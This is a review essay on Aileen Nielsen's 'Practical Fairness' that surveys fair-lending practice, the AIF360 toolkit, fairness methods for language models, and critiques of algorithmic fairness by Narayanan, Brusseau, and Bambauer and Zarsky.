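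The best recent evidence comes from American lending, where companies have had to check for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described how their firms reduced disparities relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input, retraining the model, checking whether the gap shrinks, and repeating with the next input. Several thought this no longer worked for complex models.

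Lenders mostly avoid the kind of methods Nielsen teaches in chapters 4 to 6 because they fear that using race anywhere in building a model counts as deliberate discrimination. Black and colleagues think this fear is exaggerated. Many firms don't let their model builders see demographic data. One engineer described colleagues who would "just be told to change the model" after a bad result, without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong.

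A few firms went further. One engineer had used adversarial networks and found them "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis. Others trained many models, sometimes thousands, and used demographic data only afterwards, to pick the fairest of those that performed nearly as well as the best. Some company lawyers were comfortable with this approach. The section on model selection may be the most useful part of Nielsen's chapter 5 for American lenders.

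Black and colleagues left small lenders out of their sample and did the interviews before the latest changes in federal policy. But the obstacles they found were mostly legal and commercial. Better code would not have persuaded the firms that refused to accept any loss of performance in exchange for a smaller gap.

### The state of AIF360

Nielsen preferred packages backed by an organisation, and AIF360 seemed a safe choice. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues built it at IBM to help move fairness research into industry (*AI Fairness 360*, 2018). It joined the Linux Foundation's AI arm three months before the book came out (LF AI, 2020).

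IBM's AIF360 toolkit is now barely maintained. Its latest release, version 0.6.1, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page. The code was last updated in November 2025, and the project had 210 open issues, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* page. The instructions support Python only up to version 3.11, which is several years old. People still download the toolkit roughly 21,600 times a month, but the maintainers had accepted only one outside change in a year, as of the last count on Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page. The project depended heavily on one developer, who made 160 of its 358 commits (recorded changes to the code), according to the same page.

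A reader can still use AIF360 to follow the book's examples, but should consider carefully before building a product on it. Fairlearn offers adversarial debiasing and separate cut-offs for each group. Its maintainers, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, say in *Fairlearn* (2023) that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system and that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy it.

### Which methods work for language models

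Nielsen's methods are for models that return a score or a decision about a person. A language model returns text, so there is often no approval rate to equalise or cut-off to move. Reweighting is also difficult because each training example needs a group and a label, which ordinary web pages lack.

Adversarial debiasing partly carries over to language tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on word analogies. When they asked what "doctor" becomes if "he" becomes "she", the ordinary model's top answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After debiasing, "nurse" still came first, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" followed. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) extended the approach to translation, where sentences have no gender labels, so the researchers first had to find a way to measure gender.

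Group comparisons still work for language models if there are outputs to compare. In March 2025 Oracle added a measure of whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than another. Counterfactual audits may suit language models better than loan models, because an auditor can change the name on a CV, ask the model to assess each version and compare the answers. If an employer uses the model to accept or reject applicants, all the metrics from chapter 2 also apply to those decisions.

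Membership attacks, manipulated inputs and poisoned data are problems for language models too. Provenance is harder to check than it was in 2020, because the training text comes from millions of people who were never asked for permission. Most companies that use a language model rent it from the developer and can't see its training data or change its original training. They are in the position Nielsen described in chapter 6, with a black box that someone else built.

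## How readers responded, and the dispute over engineering fairness

### Ratings and reviews

*Practical Fairness* has drawn little public comment. The editors at getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries, rated it 9 out of 10 and called its Python examples useful for model developers. But getAbstract chooses which books to summarise, so it had already judged this one worth including when it picked it after a user's suggestion in February 2021.

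Readers on Goodreads were a little less enthusiastic. By November 2025, two had given the book five stars, three had given it four and three had given it three, for an average of 3.9. Nobody had written a review. With only eight ratings, one more rating, of one star, would have lowered the average to about 3.6.

Searches of research databases and the web found no journal review of *Practical Fairness*, no signed review by a practitioner, no paper that cites the book and no course that assigns it. This is not evidence that the book is bad, because journals seldom review programming manuals and engineers who use them at work have no reason to cite them.

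### A week of questions from practitioners

The best record of practitioners discussing the book comes from DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, which made it book of the week in May 2022. Nielsen answered members' questions, and at the end of the week she could give free copies to some of those who had asked. Most of them had probably not read the book yet, so the discussion shows what they wanted from it rather than what they thought of it.

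Matthew Emerick asked Nielsen whether 100% fairness is possible. She said it isn't, under any definition, because there are many compelling definitions and a model often can't satisfy them all. O'Reilly goes further than Nielsen in its blurb, promising to help professionals use code that is "fair and free of bias".

Emerick also asked what an acceptable metric would be. Nielsen answered that it depends on which mistakes are most worrying, how high the stakes are, and whether there is a historical reason to go beyond formal equality. A life-saving medical system may need a different metric from a shop that charges some customers more than others. For the same reason, she told another member, Prateek Joshi, that it makes little sense to ask whether a medical model is fairer than a credit model.

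Several people hoped for a standard test. Tim Becker asked for a general procedure to check whether a model discriminates. Nielsen replied that there are many procedures but no single one, and pointed to two toolkits covered in her book. Someone else asked what fairness is ultimately based on. Nielsen said that nobody can settle that question, but that in areas the law regulates, algorithms should at least meet the standards on discrimination and fair process that have applied for decades. Those standards give engineers a starting point, although the American ones on discrimination have become less certain since she wrote her reply.

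In theory Nielsen would remove all bias, but in practice she worried far more about bias in policing, healthcare and education than in retail or games. When a member asked whether there are ways to catch bias before a model is in use, she said there are many, and gave two reasons why people still find it afterwards. Often either nobody had checked the model, which she called "surprisingly common", or somebody had checked it against a different definition of bias from the one its critics used.

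The same member asked whether models need to be explainable. Nielsen said explanations are sometimes necessary, but people overemphasise them in some discussions. Humans leave many of their decisions unexplained or give reasons that aren't the real ones, and an explanation can confuse more than it helps.

Nielsen gave her weakest answer to someone who worked with data from machinery sensors in the energy sector and wondered whether fairness applied to it. She said "Absolutely!", because records of energy use can reveal a lot about people, and because companies might collect more detailed data from communities of colour than from others. This is a good answer for household meters but much less convincing for a sensor inside a turbine, which is closer to what the questioner had described. Her broad definition of fairness makes it hard for her to tell anyone that it doesn't apply to their work.

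Nielsen warned that training a model to resist manipulated inputs can widen the gap in error rates between groups. She conceded that fairness methods are less developed for systems that keep learning after release or learn from unlabelled data. Her example of what can go wrong was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that "rapidly went bad".

### A textbook with a different purpose

Nielsen recommended that beginners learn about fairness metrics from a 2018 talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on 21 definitions of fairness and their politics. Narayanan later published a textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who helped invent the post-processing method that gives each group its own cut-off. According to Goodreads (2019), an ebook version of the textbook came out in 2019, before Nielsen's book.

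The two books cover overlapping subjects for different readers. The textbook is for students of machine learning, and its publisher says it teaches them to do quantitative work while "reflecting critically on its foundations". Nielsen wrote for people who already have a model and a job to do, and she deliberately left out the philosophy.

De Pin's review, *S. Barocas, M. Hardt and A. Narayanan. Fairness and Machine Learning* (2026), describes how Barocas and his co-authors spend their second chapter on whether automating a decision is legitimate at all. Later they ask why discrimination is wrong, compare three views of equal opportunity, and find that fairness metrics match those views only loosely. The main reason is that a moral judgement about a gap between groups depends on what caused the gap, which the statistics alone don't reveal.

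Nielsen's book is probably more useful to an engineer who has to deliver a model next month, but an engineer who has to defend a choice of metric to a sceptical lawyer needs the textbook. The textbook is free online, and De Pin recommends it to anyone interested in the ethics of machine learning, although two of its chapters are difficult. The university course *CS 281 Ethics of AI* (2025) lists it as the textbook for its unit on fairness and bias.

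### Narayanan's case for judging institutions

Narayanan has since become a sharp critic of the field. He calls writing the textbook "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". Neither he nor James Brusseau, the other critic discussed here, mentions *Practical Fairness*, but their objections apply to any attempt to engineer fairness into a model.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that asking whether an algorithm can be fair can mean two things. If the question is about the model's statistics, the answer is little help in understanding what happens to people. If it is about the whole system that makes the decision, including the officials who use the model and the rules for appeals, nobody can answer it by studying the model.

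Nielsen's chapter 6 discusses COMPAS, a secret crime-prediction program. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no gap. It would still be debatable whether a state should lock people up for crimes they haven't committed yet, and comparing groups can't settle that question.

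His best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product can pick good employees. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that scores people more or less at random will tend to approve every group at the same rate, so it can pass all three of the equity metrics described earlier and still be useless. Fairness metrics can't detect this problem, and a good result may help sell the product.

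Narayanan also thinks that these tools demean the people who have to perform for them, and that employers mostly use them for low-paid work such as retail and call centres. Fairness metrics don't capture that pattern either, because each one measures a single system.

He sorts the harms that fairness work has failed to fix by cause. In some cases the institution was already broken, and the gap between groups was a symptom. In others, people had no way to appeal. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. Appeals require human staff, and institutions often automated to save money on staff.

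The remaining cases are political. Amazon said that cost and efficiency determined where it offered free same-day delivery in 2016. Reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan thinks that no definition of fairness can settle how much of the country's history of segregation Amazon should make up for, and that the question is a matter for democratic politics.

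He concedes that the movement has had some successes. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a CV screener biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. All three changes followed public scrutiny or legal pressure, and in each case the algorithm itself was the problem.

### Brusseau's case for starting again

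Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, goes much further in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (2025). He wants computer scientists to abandon fairness metrics and delete the work they have done on them. He thinks they start with formulas and call the results fairness, when they should start with an idea of fairness and then look for formulas. He starts from Aristotle's rule that we should treat equals equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to their differences.

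Brusseau's targets include the talk by Narayanan that Nielsen recommended. He argues that each definition of fairness in the talk takes one group's point of view and ignores everyone else's. For example, a defendant wants the court to jail as few harmless people as possible, while a future victim wants it to release as few dangerous people as possible. Brusseau also argues that Narayanan must already have had some idea of what fairness is to recognise the 21 formulas he collected as definitions of it. He thinks the real work is to spell out that idea.

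This is a fair challenge to Nielsen, who chose to take many notions for granted. But Brusseau's statistical arguments are weaker. He says that COMPAS made more mistakes about Black defendants because there were more of them in the high-risk group. He also says that, by ProPublica's logic, an employer with mostly male applicants would be unfair to men because it turns down more of them.

This confuses numbers with rates. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for similar jobs, all of them qualified, and the employer rejects a tenth of each group. It rejects 90 men and 10 women, but because the rates are equal, a comparison like ProPublica's would show no disparity. A better defence of COMPAS is that when one group is rearrested more often, a model whose scores mean the same thing for both groups will usually have a higher false alarm rate for that group.

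Brusseau also describes a talk in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered a disease that is much more common in women. An accurate test will give more women than men a false alarm. To even this out without missing more sick women, doctors would have to exaggerate the risk to men. Brusseau takes this absurd result as proof that the whole approach has failed. But it is at least as reasonable to conclude that nobody should equalise false alarms in this case, as Nielsen's advice to fit the metric to the domain would suggest.

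Brusseau proposes comparing every person with every other, instead of comparing groups, and looking for inconsistent treatment. That would have exposed the bank whose model approved southerners and rejected northerners with identical finances, but only if someone had already decided that an applicant's address shouldn't count. An engineer who follows Aristotle's rule still has to decide which differences matter.

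### The case for deliberate trade-offs

Bambauer and Zarsky accept that every system is unfair in some way and ask what a responsible developer should do about it. They imagine a court choosing between three programs that predict whether a defendant is dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but more often exaggerates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. The second spreads its errors evenly across groups but makes slightly more of them. The third is as accurate as the first and as even as the second but needs much more sensitive personal data.

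None of the three is best in every respect. If the law doesn't say which kind of fairness comes first, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any choice that the developer made deliberately and with good reasons, and would call the resulting system "fair enough". They encourage developers to write those reasons down.

They are no excuse for leaving flaws that a developer could fix without making the system much less fair in other ways. One medical algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had often received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were and directed treatment away from them. A better measure of illness would probably make the algorithm both more accurate and less biased.

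The first step in their checklist, which engineers can easily skip, is to ask whether to rank people at all. Sometimes a queue or a lottery is better, especially when the people who would win differ little from those who would lose. The bank's 2,000 applicants with identical finances are a very clear case for a lottery.

Bambauer and Zarsky also insist that critics compare an algorithm with the people it would replace, who may be less accurate, more biased and just as hard to understand. That is a useful reply to anyone who wants to ban a system for being imperfect. But "fair enough" is a lenient standard, because the company judges its own trade-offs and the defendants have no say in them. Bambauer and Zarsky also assume that it is legitimate to use AI to make or support decisions about people, while Narayanan wants to examine that legitimacy case by case.

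### Do better metrics improve lives?

Evidence from Kentucky, which Narayanan cites, suggests that a better metric may not help much on its own. After the state gave judges risk scores to use in bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, so an engineer who improved the model's fairness metrics would not have addressed the cause of the gap.

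The engineers' approach looks more effective in other cases. If a bank lets its model approve loans with no human involved, changing the cut-off immediately changes who gets a loan. So the value of a better metric probably depends on how many people and rules stand between the model's output and the person it affects. Even at the bank, an applicant who gets a loan and can't repay it may end up worse off than one who was refused.

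The sides also disagree about what engineers should be allowed to decide. Nielsen and Narayanan both think that technical staff end up making choices about who gets what. Nielsen wants them to make those choices well, but Narayanan replies that technical staff in public bodies have no proper authority to make them, and that the problem is worst when they pick whatever is technically convenient. He says that algorithms for allocating organ transplants have put overall benefit ahead of other values, such as what particular patients deserve, with little public debate.

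Engineers in private companies may have too little power. Some of the lenders described earlier wouldn't let the people who built their models see demographic data, so an engineer there couldn't use most of chapters 4 to 6 of Nielsen's book.

### How much of the criticism applies to Nielsen

Nielsen had already accepted some of this in 2020. She writes in her preface that fairness has no "one-size-fits-all solution" and that technical fixes are not enough without legal, economic and social ones. Her definition of fairness is also wider than the one Narayanan attacks. It covers arbitrary decisions, which she discusses in chapter 8. Her law chapter has headings on due process and the right to an explanation, which are close to the protections he finds missing.

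Engineering textbooks have shifted in the same direction. *Fairness*, a chapter in an online textbook on building machine-learning systems, teaches that fairness concerns the entire system and that discussions of it are "often necessarily political".

Nielsen is more open to criticism for trying to keep politics out of her book. Narayanan thinks that the field's attempts to avoid politics only hide the choices involved. Nielsen's focus on "obvious injustice" helps with a CV screener that marks down women, but not with Amazon's delivery map, where people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what the company owes anyone.

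Nielsen's advice on how engineers should use metrics is also open to criticism. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat a bad result on a fairness metric as a warning that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, and they say nobody should treat the metric as a constraint to satisfy. Many of the methods in Nielsen's chapters 4 to 6 aim to improve a metric. An engineer who does only that may remove the warning without fixing the underlying problem.

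Nielsen's third aim, for readers to advise colleagues on "whatever machine learning products you are developing", assumes that there will be a product. A second edition could easily add Bambauer and Zarsky's preliminary question about lotteries and queues, but Narayanan's remedy would be harder to fit into a manual. He thinks the public will fiercely resist a fairness rule it dislikes, however well scholars argue for it, so people who want such rules have to win over the public first. The American government's retreat from disparate impact since 2025 gives his view some support.
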